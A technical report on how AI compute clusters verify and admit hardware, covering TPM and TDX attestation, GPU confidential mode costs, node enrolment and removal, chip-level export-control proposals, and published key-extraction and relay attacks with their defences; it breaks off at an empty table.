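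Software can add to these registers but can't set them to a value of its choice. To reach the expected final value, the machine has to report the expected pieces in the expected order. On request, the TPM signs the register values together with a nonce, and the signed result is called a quote. When the code changes, a TPM keeps the same key but signs different values, whereas DICE changes the key.

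A TPM's maker installs an endorsement key, usually with a certificate. This key normally only decrypts, so a separate attestation key signs quotes. To link the two keys, the owner's admission service encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and names the attestation key in the same message. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds the named key. When node 17 returns the correct secret, this shows that both keys are in the same TPM, and the service can certify the attestation key.

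A TPM quote helps the owner more than the tenants. It records what the host loaded at startup but doesn't stop the host from reading a tenant's memory. An owner with full control of node 17 could boot approved software, produce a good quote, and then use ordinary administrator tools to read tenant A's model.

Tenant A needs a confidential virtual machine, a form of trusted execution environment, for protection from the owner. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host doesn't have. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how TDX produces a report. The virtual machine requests its measurements from a protected Intel module and passes them to a separate protected program, which signs them with a key that Intel's certificates cover. The tenant checks the signature and compares the measurements with those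 of the software it meant to start.

### Combining the two reports

The GPU's confidential mode only works with a confidential virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver holds the keys for the encrypted link, so if it ran in an ordinary virtual machine, the owner of the physical machine could read the keys from memory. The GPU also can't inspect the driver, which runs on the CPU, so the CPU's report has to cover it.

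Tenant A can link the reports by first checking the CPU's report remotely. This confirms that tenant A's own software, including the GPU verifier, is running in a confidential virtual machine. Tenant A can then accept the verifier's result for the GPU. If it rents all of node 17, it needs a report from each of the 8 GPUs.

A service can also combine the CPU and GPU evidence. Intel's Trust Authority checks the CPU's report itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's signed response and includes that response in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. A tenant whose jobs wait for the combined result therefore can't start them during an NVIDIA outage, even if every machine in the cluster is working.

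Using the same nonce in both reports shows that both are recent. It doesn't show that the CPU and GPU are in the same server, since a dishonest host could relay a request to a GPU elsewhere.

Schambach and colleagues point out another gap in clusters that use Kubernetes to start and manage workloads, as many do. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine that has passed its checks. Their system sends the CPU and GPU reports to one service, then separately measures the AI application inside the virtual machine. The service gives decryption keys only to an application that matches the tenant's policy. The system also disables the tools that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

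### What confidential mode costs

The lasting overhead comes from encrypting the traffic, since reports are checked only occasionally. Published figures for this overhead range from almost nothing to more than half of a GPU's output.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the most controlled of these comparisons. Each workload ran with and without confidential mode on the same GPUs, in one server with eight B200s and identical disks. Schambach and colleagues compared an H200 in confidential mode with the same GPU in an ordinary virtual machine. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports 20-minute tests on one H100 that repeatedly swapped between three language models.

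| Test | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Median 1.2% less throughput, worst case 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, patched software, long answers | About 1.5% or 3% less throughput |
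| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers, or a tuned mixture-of-experts model | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8-billion-parameter model, short answers | 62.8% less throughput for single requests, 35.0% for batches of 64 |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, swapped in and out | About 31–41% less throughput |

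Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report their result the other way round, as 45–70% higher throughput without confidential mode. The table converts it.

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the single-GPU slowdown to how often the CPU sends work to the GPU. Each submission took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, a step took 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the submissions into one, the ratio fell to 1.04. Standard serving software also copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for that copy, and moving the copy to a separate thread removed most of the 34–39% loss.

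This probably explains some of the large loss on the H200, where the model was small and its steps were short, so fixed delays took up a larger share of the time. The two tests used different GPUs and software, so comparing them can't confirm this. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting low losses, but they publish the high ones too.

Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the loss they measured mainly to loading models over the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured copying to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it, although another of their tests reached about 10 in confidential mode. A tenant who loads one model and keeps it in GPU memory goes through this slower transfer only once.

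Jobs that span several nodes would be a further problem for the example cluster. Confidential mode blocked the usual direct transfer between a GPU and the network card, so data had to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect of this, or how long attestation and startup take, so this report has no figure for a training run across all 64 nodes.

### What a valid report establishes

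If every check on a GPU's report succeeds, tenant A may conclude:

> A chip produced this report after the verifier chose the nonce. The chip was able to use an identity key that NVIDIA had certified and that NVIDIA's status service did not list as revoked. The measurements in the report matched those NVIDIA published for the firmware and driver versions it names.

Each part of that sentence relies on someone:

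| Part of the sentence | What supports it | Whom tenant A must trust |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA certified the identity key | The certificate chain and the verifier's copy of the root | NVIDIA's issuers and factory, and whoever installed the root |
| The chip can use that key | The device key's signature on the attestation key, and the attestation key's signature on the report | NVIDIA's chip designers, to have kept both keys inside the chip |
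| NVIDIA has not revoked it | The reply from the status service | NVIDIA, to discover stolen keys and revoke them promptly |
| The report is recent | The nonce | Whoever wrote the verifier, to generate an unpredictable nonce each time |
| The measurements are true | The GPU's startup code, which takes them | NVIDIA's engineers, since outsiders can't inspect most of that code |
| The measurements match approved versions | The signed reference manifests | NVIDIA, to approve only sound firmware and withdraw flawed versions |
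| The verifier carried out the checks | The CPU's report on the virtual machine, or a remote service's signature | Intel or AMD for a local verifier; NVIDIA, and Intel if its service combines the results, for a remote one |

Tenant A can therefore verify the GPU without taking the owner's word for its firmware, but only by relying heavily on NVIDIA. As with a maker's certificate under 802.1AR, nothing in the table shows which cluster the chip belongs to. If the operator of the rogue 65th server bought 8 genuine H100s and kept their firmware up to date, each could pass every check.

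## From genuine hardware to admitted hardware

Only the owner can vouch that a genuine chip belongs in a particular cluster, because that depends on who bought the chip and what they decided to do with it. This can change while the chip and its maker's certificate stay the same. Admission therefore depends on the owner's records as much as on the maker's keys, and someone who can edit those records can admit a rogue node without breaking any cryptography.

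### Admitting node 17

Suppose the owner of the example cluster has just ordered node 17. A list of server identities would catch a wrong server but not a wrong accelerator inside the right one, so the owner's inventory should hold nine identities for the node: one for the server and one for each of its 8 accelerators. Admission could then run like this:

1. Before delivery, the maker sends the owner the nine identities, separately from the shipment. The owner records them, along with the firmware versions it will accept.
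2. An engineer connects the server. The switch places it on a restricted network that reaches only the admission service.
3. The service challenges the server's maker-installed key and collects the identity certificate of each accelerator. It compares all nine identities with the record.
4. The service requests attestation reports from the host and the accelerators, checks the signatures, and compares the firmware with the versions the owner accepts.
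5. The node generates a new key pair, and the service issues a local certificate for it. It also marks the record as enrolled, so that a clone can't enrol later.
6. Node 17 uses the local certificate to log in to the main network through 802.1X.
7. The scheduler adds node 17 to the machines that may receive jobs.
8. When a job starts, a key service gives node 17 the keys for its traffic with the other nodes in that job.

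The separate delivery in step 1 guards against a swap in transit. If the owner recorded whatever identities the server presented on arrival, a substitute would enter the inventory as node 17.

Attestation has to come before the local certificate because most services in the cluster will check only the certificate. If a node with altered firmware got a certificate before attestation, it could go straight to the file store. Fortanix's *How does the attestation process guarantee hardware integrity?* describes a commercial product in which a program on each enrolled node sends attestation evidence and receives its certificate only after the evidence passes.

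### Keys for the network between accelerators

The login in step 6 doesn't cover InfiniBand or NVLink, so those links need their own controls.

An InfiniBand partition key is a 16-bit number that marks which group a packet belongs to. It isn't secret, and it crosses the network unencrypted. A central manager sets which groups each network adapter may join, and adapters drop packets from other groups. This keeps tenants A and B apart as long as the manager and the adapters work correctly, but it doesn't stop someone with access to a cable from reading the packets.

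Encrypting accelerator traffic would prevent an accelerator without the right key from taking part in a job, even if it could connect to the network. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that the H100 already has circuits for encrypting its PCIe traffic, and that NVLink ports would probably need similar ones to protect jobs that use several GPUs.

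The owner then has to choose how many nodes share a key. One key for the whole job is simple, but any node that holds it can forge traffic from any other. With a separate key for each pair, n nodes need n(n − 1)/2 keys, which is 120 for a job on 16 nodes and 2,016 for all 64. If every accelerator needed its own keys, the full cluster of 512 would need 130,816. Separate keys make it easier to remove a node, because the others only have to delete the keys they shared with it. With a shared key, the owner has to replace the key on every remaining node.

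### When the machine and the record disagree

Step 3 keeps out the rogue 65th server, with its 8 genuine H100s, only if every service requires the owner's certificate. If the file store also accepts NVIDIA's root as sufficient, the rogue server can skip the admission service and present its genuine GPUs directly to the file store.

A repair can look like an attack. Suppose node 17's motherboard fails and a technician replaces it. The server's identity key and TPM leave with the old board, so the admission service finds 8 known accelerators attached to an unknown host. It should refuse the node until someone confirms the repair. The confirmation should name the new board's identity, as supplied by the maker. A second person should approve it, since an insider could otherwise admit a rogue machine by reporting a repair. The owner also has to retire the old board's identity, because the board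 may still contain a working key that someone could recover from the scrap.

Replacing an accelerator causes the opposite problem. The server's local certificate still works, so node 17 logs in normally with an unrecorded chip inside. The owner will notice only if the admission service checks the accelerators again. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators must expect regular replacements.

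If the owner sells node 17, the maker's certificate stays valid so that the buyer can enrol the machine in another cluster. The seller has to erase the local key and revoke the local certificate. The maker's sales records still show the first owner, so the buyer can't use them to confirm that the seller had the right to sell. It would help if the first owner signed a statement transferring the machine to the buyer's public key, and each later seller added another. The buyer could then trace the sales back to the maker.

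Someone may also alter node 17 after it has passed every check, which boot measurements can't reveal. Microsoft attests the hosts in its own cloud and, after startup, also applies code-signing rules to drivers and other programs with deep access to the system. The rules specify which signatures are valid, and a violation alerts the company's security team. The example cluster could add local certificates that last one day and require a new attestation report for each renewal. An attacker who changed a measured file would then lose access within a day. One who exploited a flaw in approved software and stayed in memory might not, because the measurements would still match. Regular reboots would remove that attacker, though another exploit could restore their access.

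### A genuine host with a substituted GPU

Tenant A has particular reason to worry about swapped accelerators, because the company that owns the machine can open it. Gu and colleagues count this among the threats NVIDIA's confidential mode must withstand. They assume an attacker may detach and reattach GPUs, remove them from the server, or reassign them from one virtual machine to another.

If the swap takes place during a job, the new GPU can't read the traffic because it doesn't have the session keys that the old one agreed with tenant A's virtual machine. Before setting up a new session, tenant A's software must repeat the attestation and compare the new GPU's identity with the record. Gu and colleagues also describe a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible to the rest of the machine, which makes it harder to carry tenant A's model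 away in a removed GPU.

If the swap happens before the job, tenant A's only defence is the list of identities, because any up-to-date H100 would pass attestation alone. Comparing the GPU's identity with node 17's record would expose a GPU from outside the cluster, but the host might instead forward the attestation request to a listed GPU in node 18. That GPU would pass a check against the cluster's whole inventory, so only a check against node 17's entry would catch it. Even that check would pass if the host forwarded requests to node 17's real GPU while running tenant A's work elsewhere.

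Evidence that the parts are physically in the same machine is still missing. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) provides part of it with a design that uses TPM measurements to tie a confidential virtual machine's report to one physical chassis. This covers only the virtual machine and its host, so node 17's GPUs would still need their own link. Proving which AI chips belong to the same cluster is a larger version of this problem, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes as unsolved, especially when the cluster mixes different kinds of device.

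### When the user's device decides

So far the owner has kept the list, and tenants have had to trust what the owner says is on it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too large for a phone or laptop, moves the last check to the user's device.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, describes an admission process that begins at the factory. Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. After delivery, several Apple teams check the server again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in the server's Secure Enclave, a protected processor.

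When a user makes a request, it reaches a server like this:

1. The user's phone asks a load balancer for available servers and receives a small selection.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate.
3. It compares each server's attested software measurements with a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

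If Apple admitted a doctored server, the server would still have to present software listed in the log, which outside researchers can check. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so researchers may have to wait to inspect a release that is already in use.

Apple also plans for an attacker getting a compromised server through all of this. Requests don't reveal the user's identity to the load balancer. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is authorised without identifying the user. An attacker who controls one server can therefore read some of the requests that happen to reach it, but can't direct a chosen person's requests there. The example cluster lacks this protection because its scheduler records which tenant owns each job. An intruder who controlled the scheduler and one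 bad node could send all of tenant A's work to that node.

The original system ran only on Apple's own chips in its own servers. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chips, so it can no longer rely on having built the hardware itself. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two replacements for that assurance. First, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. Second, for components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen key from one vendor shouldn't be enough to pass.

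Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect it. Not all of these protections were in place at launch, and Apple said it would phase them in during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers were still running alongside the new ones and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

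Apple still certifies the servers, approves their software, and writes the phone code that checks them. The phone protects its user from a rogue server, from Google, and from changes Apple might try to make in secret. It doesn't protect the user from a bad decision that Apple makes openly but nobody notices in the log.

Tenant A could adopt the public ledger without the rest of the system. The cluster's owner would have to publish each node's identity there before tenants would use the node. The owner could still add a doctored machine, but its entry would be permanent and visible to every tenant.

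### When anyone may join

Some networks have no owner to keep a list. Strangers contribute machines, usually for payment, and the network accepts any that pass a test. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes blockchain-related projects that use attestation as the test. A machine can join from anywhere in the world if it presents a report with a trusted status.

An open network that admits machines on attestation alone is relying on it for a job that processor makers didn't design it to do alone. Intel and AMD expect a data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware, so their protections don't cover physical attacks on the memory connections. In an open network, the person with physical access is the stranger whose machine is being judged. Chuang and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that reads traffic between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract a key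 that let them forge Intel attestation reports. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while running the actual work with no protection. The next section explains the attack.

According to Chuang and colleagues, several projects responded by changing what they check. Some now require evidence that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Others are moving to lists of individual processors in locations known to be secure.

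Phala, whose dstack software was among the systems they attacked, documents one version of the first approach for machines on Google Cloud. The software produces an Intel TDX report, hashes it, and includes the hash in a second report, which comes from a virtual TPM certified by Google's certificate authority. Someone with a stolen Intel key could still forge the first report but would also need a matching TPM report from Google's cloud.

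Both changes make the networks less open. A list of approved processors is effectively an owner's inventory, and someone has to maintain it. A rule that accepts only machines in certain data centres leaves admission partly to the companies that run them. In the example cluster, a good attestation report from a machine in an unknown location is likewise weak evidence if its operator has something to gain by cheating.

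### The fixed-set proposal

Each of these arrangements keeps unwanted machines out of a network. In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research institute, Kulp and colleagues proposed using the same tools to restrict the chips' owner. Under their "fixed set" proposal, chips would communicate at full speed only with approved partners.

The purpose is to support export controls. A government may allow the sale of gaming chips but restrict the more powerful chips used in data centres, and a buyer could try to get around the restriction by connecting thousands of gaming chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* quotes the RAND report's aim of preventing "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer".

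In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each one to connect only with the others in it. Data would move quickly within the pod but very slowly to anything outside. A hardware root of trust would protect the list of authorised partners, and the chips would disable themselves if they detected altered firmware or an added chip.

Slow outside links matter because chips that train a model together have to keep combining their results. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, each training step produces a correction to every parameter, or about 140 gigabytes of data at 16 bits per correction. Sending that much data takes about a third of a second at 400 gigabytes per second, but 140 seconds over a link capped at 1 gigabyte per second. Ordinary training would repeat that delay at every step.

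O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on how many others each chip can connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its partner's identity before exchanging data. Raising the cap requires authorisation from a trusted body such as a regulator. It is hard to decide which component should count the connections. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the owner may be able to tamper with it. A switch or network card is harder to alter but can monitor only its immediate neighbours. They suggest that chips encrypt everything they send, so that whoever issues the decryption keys controls how many chips can work together. Occasional identity challenges would need less new hardware but give weaker protection.

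The proposal faces several objections:

- *A few broken chips may be enough.* Pods can train copies of a model separately and exchange only averaged corrections. An owner who tampered with one or two chips in each pod could use them as a bridge, which is much cheaper than altering every chip.
- *There is another way out of the chip.* Data can travel over PCIe to the server's CPU and on to another pod. This is slower, and a manufacturer could add delays to make it slower still, but the same connection carries ordinary work.
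- *Training may need less communication.* If pods combined their corrections once every 500 steps and the model still trained well, the 140-second delay in the example would average 0.28 seconds per step.
- *Chips fail.* A pod that can't accept replacements shrinks over time. A secure way to replace them would have to prevent the owner from using it to add extra chips, and O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question.

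The third objection is the most damaging because better chip engineering wouldn't answer it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly forecasts modest near-term benefits that may shrink rapidly as distributed training improves. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* still lists fixed sets as one possible way to enforce export rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says engineers have barely examined the hardware mechanisms that such policy proposals invoke.

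### Removing a node, and removing the wrong one

When the owner of the example cluster removes node 17, revoking its certificate is only part of the work. The node may hold several other things that still give it access:

| What node 17 still has | What the owner should do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A place on the scheduler's list | Delete it | New jobs continue to arrive |
| A local certificate | Revoke it | The node can log in until the certificate expires |
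| A ticket for quick reconnection | Make the login server check for revocation every time | The node may be able to rejoin for up to seven days |
| A shared key for job traffic | Give the remaining nodes a new one | The node can read and forge the job's traffic |
| A recent attestation result | Notify the services that accepted it | Those services may go on accepting it |
| The maker's identity key | Mark the inventory record as retired | The node can enrol again |

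How quickly to remove a node depends on the reason. If node 17 is simply old, the scheduler can stop sending it new jobs and let the current ones finish. If the owner suspects an intruder, it should cut the node off at once, even though tenants will lose any unsaved work.

Wrongly removing a legitimate node can be just as disruptive. In ordinary large-scale training, every node has to finish a step before the next step can begin, so excluding node 17 by mistake would halt the job on all 64. All 64 nodes could also be excluded at once. If they run the same GPU firmware and NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind that firmware's reference values, they will all fail their next check. At a hypothetical price of $2 per accelerator per hour, the owner would lose about $24,600 a day.

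Checking nodes more often wrongly excludes more of them. Checking 64 nodes every hour means 1,536 checks a day. If one check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as a lost message, the system will wrongly exclude a node about three times every two days. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce that to about once every 650 days if the errors were independent. It would also give a compromised node an extra hour before exclusion, and it wouldn't help during an outage, when one failure is likely to follow another.

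A better rule depends on why the check failed. An unknown identity or an invalid signature is good reason to exclude a node immediately. If the verifier can't reach NVIDIA's service, the owner might let current jobs continue for a limited time but send no new ones. A node with outdated firmware can go back to the restricted network for an update. The time limit matters because an attacker may try to exploit the more lenient rules, for example by blocking the connection to NVIDIA.

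The owner of an ordinary cluster can correct a mistake by restoring the node. Under the fixed-set proposal, the chip enforces the restriction against its owner, so a chip that wrongly disabled itself would stay disabled unless the manufacturer or regulator had kept a way to restore it. An attacker who gained control of that restoration mechanism could evade the restriction.

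## Stolen device keys, borrowed reports and evidence of location

An attestation report can pass every check even when the tenant's work is running on a different machine. The attacker may have copied a chip's key, or may be passing the tenant's challenges to a genuine chip elsewhere. The two attacks need different remedies, although in both cases the verifier receives a valid signature, a fresh nonce and approved measurements.

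### Extraction and relay

Suppose the operator of the rogue 65th server wants tenant A's model. In an extraction attack, he gets the private key out of a processor he owns and uses it to sign reports he wrote himself. In a relay attack, he leaves every key inside its chip, forwards tenant A's challenge to a genuine, correctly configured machine, and presents that machine's answer as his own server's.

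| | Extraction | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A copy of the key | A genuine chip that will answer each challenge |
| What the report can claim | Anything he writes | Only the real state of the genuine chip |
| Where he can use it | On any number of machines | Wherever he can still reach the genuine chip |
| What a fresh nonce does | Nothing, because he can sign it | Nothing, because he can forward it |
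| What revocation does | Stops the stolen key, once the issuer learns of the theft | Cuts off a chip whose key is still safe |

The victim of a relay attack may never notice it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a false endpoint that lets an attacker read a client's request, then passes the request to the real service and returns the correct answer.

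As in the login exchange, the remedy is to tie the report to the connection. Some earlier designs did this with a reusable credential, so anyone who stole the credential could separate the two again. TLSLatch, a 2026 design, ties attestation to the individual session without requiring changes to the service's TLS software.

### TEE.fail: a stolen Intel key and a borrowed NVIDIA report

Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025, and it became a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory and control of its operating system. A machine's owner has both, but another tenant or a network intruder lacks the physical access.

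The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. A news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* puts it at three minutes.

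The underlying weakness is that these server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees only encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

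The results differ for each of the three chip makers:

- *Intel.* On a 5th-generation Xeon server processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. Intel's system rated the machine "UpToDate", its highest status. With this key they could certify attestation keys of their own and sign reports for software running with no protection at all. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.
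- *AMD.* On a Zen 5 server processor, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. A newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software didn't prevent this, because they were reading the memory connection directly. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists AMD attestation keys among those extracted, but the poster reports only the OpenSSL keys.
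- *NVIDIA.* They extracted no NVIDIA key. The GPU report that they borrowed from another computer was genuine, and their forged Intel report vouched for the host that presented it.

In its announcement, Intel lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. All of them use DDR5, the current type of server memory. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before, worked on 3rd-generation Xeons with the older DDR4.

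### When physical attacks are out of scope

Intel replied that TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also describes them as out of scope and says the company plans no mitigations. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) can't fix the memory encryption on existing chips.

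Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In his view, many customers buy enclaves for that protection, even though the chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they designed the product to stop. Whether the exclusion matters to tenant A depends on whom tenant A trusts.

The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters little to tenant A if the building is well guarded and tenant A trusts the owner to keep strangers away from the machines. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. An attacker there would have to bring equipment in, attach it to a live server and leave with the results, probably with help from several people. Confidential mode still protects against an intruder who takes over the host's software.

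A secure building doesn't help, however, if tenant A accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor. The rogue server's operator could extract a key from a processor in his garage and use it to sign the rogue server's reports, without anyone touching a machine in the owner's building. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, says that the attestation looks identical whether the machine is in a large data centre or a garage. Tenant A therefore needs evidence that the report came from a processor inside the building.

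If tenant A doesn't trust the owner, a valid report from an affected processor adds little to the owner's promise not to tamper with the machine. The owner can open the server and control its operating system, and so is best placed to carry out the attack. Evidence of location doesn't help either, because the building belongs to the owner.

An honest owner may also act under legal compulsion. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The engineer suggests that orders to both a cloud company and a chip maker could defeat the protection, though this argument is partly speculative.

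### Tying the GPU to the host and the virtual machine

The borrowed NVIDIA report worked because it didn't identify the host that presented it. Intel's combined service, described earlier, even allows the GPU to be in a remote server, as long as the GPU's driver runs there too.

Two designs put the GPU's evidence inside the host's. In *C8s* (2026), a system for running confidential workloads under Kubernetes, each node's combined report includes the GPU's evidence, which one service checks alongside the CPU's measurements. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a virtual machine that collects the NVIDIA report and places it in the user-data field of its own Intel report. That field holds 64 bytes, enough for a hash of the NVIDIA report but not the report itself.

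Intel's signature then covers both, so nobody can swap the NVIDIA report afterwards. How much this proves depends on the software in the virtual machine. If its driver establishes encryption keys with the same GPU that signed the report, a relay gains the host very little, because only that GPU, wherever it is, can decrypt tenant A's data. But a thief with a stolen Intel key can forge the outer report and put any borrowed GPU report inside it. Nesting therefore stops an ordinary relay but not the combination of key extraction and relay that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

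The decentralised system also checks the network address. After a virtual machine first starts, all its later attestation requests must come from the same IP address, which makes it harder to copy the machine's encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. But a host that controls its own network could still send a distant machine's traffic through the original address.

Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the combined result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to one another, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". Tenant A could refuse to release its model unless the value was "true". The draft does not define what evidence a verifier needs before setting the value. It is an individual proposal,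 not an adopted standard, and it lapses on 22 November 2026 unless renewed.

Their model makes two assumptions that matter for node 17. The first is that the set of components never changes after setup, so the host has to block any new GPU or repeat the attestation. The second is that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, though a tenant using all 8 accelerators for one model would normally do so. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts NVLink traffic on systems with several GPUs, so the hardware can protect this kind of sharing even though this format doesn't cover it.

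IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* names TEE-IO and Intel's TDX Connect as the next step after today's encrypted buffers. In TEE-IO's general design, the processor itself checks a device, sets up an encrypted link to it and gives it access to the virtual machine's protected memory. The processor's report could then cover the link as well as the virtual machine. Tenant A would still depend on that report to learn about the link, so a stolen processor key would remain a problem.

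### Tying the virtual machine to a building

*Proof of Cloud*, by Filip Rezabek, Quintus Kilbourn and colleagues, examines the link between the virtual machine and its host. It describes a "mix-and-match" attack in which the attacker runs the virtual machine on their own server but forwards every TPM request to a machine in a reputable cloud. A verifier who checks the Intel and TPM reports separately will accept both.

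Their defence uses measurements that appear in both reports. For a tenant renting a whole server, it works like this:

1. As the server starts, an Intel startup feature records the host's software in the physical TPM, including the program that provides a virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM can use its signing key only if those records match the expected ones.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its Intel report.
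4. The verifier requests both reports with the same nonce. It checks that the key in step 3 signed the TPM report and that the startup measurements agree.

The cloud company certifies the physical TPM, so a successful check also shows whose building the server is in. The method assumes that the company won't attack its own machines, and that the harm to its reputation if discovered would outweigh any gain. The evidence is weaker if the company itself runs the host software and the virtual TPM, because the evidence then depends on the company operating them honestly. AMD's processors don't yet record the running measurements that the comparison needs.

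Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the design resists relay, assuming the attacker can't forge hardware signatures. A stolen Intel key breaks that assumption. The attacker would still need a matching TPM report, but might be able to get one by renting a machine in the same cloud. A list of the specific processors in the building would make this harder, because the stolen key would have to belong to a processor on the list.

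Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let a data-centre operator create such a list. The operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls, and a verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. Kostal and colleagues' format already includes a field for the identifier. At the time of the Ritual engineer's review, Intel had published the specification but hadn't released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

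The review found large differences in what cloud companies currently sign:

| Provider | Evidence that the machine is in its data centre |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate for the virtual machine's TPM |
| Amazon's Nitro | Amazon signs the whole attestation, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory |
| Google Cloud | Nothing in the Intel TDX report itself |
| OVH and OpenMetal | None, though both rent out whole TDX servers |

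Google publishes its firmware, and the engineer says anyone who runs it on a TDX server at home gets a report indistinguishable from one made in Google's data centre. Verifiers can look for other evidence, such as the Google-certified TPM report that Phala uses. Flashbots says its verifier can now check whether a machine is in Google Cloud.

If an operator won't sign anything, outside witnesses can vouch for its machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website* describes a signed registry of cloud servers' hardware identities. zkVerify (2025), a project working with the alliance, describes checks in which participants run prepared scripts, send random challenges and compare hashes of the results. The effort was still small at that point, and zkVerify expected a sixth machine to be added within weeks.

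The alliance plans three levels of evidence: human witnesses, TPM checks based on Rezabek and colleagues' design, and continuous monitoring. According to the Ritual engineer, only the first was operating, and the public couldn't yet search the registry. Checking every processor in person would also be slow. Witnesses can confirm where a server was when they saw it, but if someone later moves it, its registry entry won't update automatically, and the new holder could extract a key from a processor that is still listed.

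### Measuring distance by network delay

Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) suggests estimating a machine's location as an alternative to tying it to known hardware. The estimate relies on a physical limit, since signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in a known place sends a message and receives a reply after time t, the machine that replied can be no further away than:

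- maximum distance = ½ × t × 200,000 km per second

A reply after one millisecond puts the machine within 100 kilometres. Several servers give several circles, and the machine must be where they overlap.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented GPUs. They also tested whether the method would reject false locations:

| Test | Servers that gave a usable reply | Result for the claimed site | False locations |
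|---|---|---|---|
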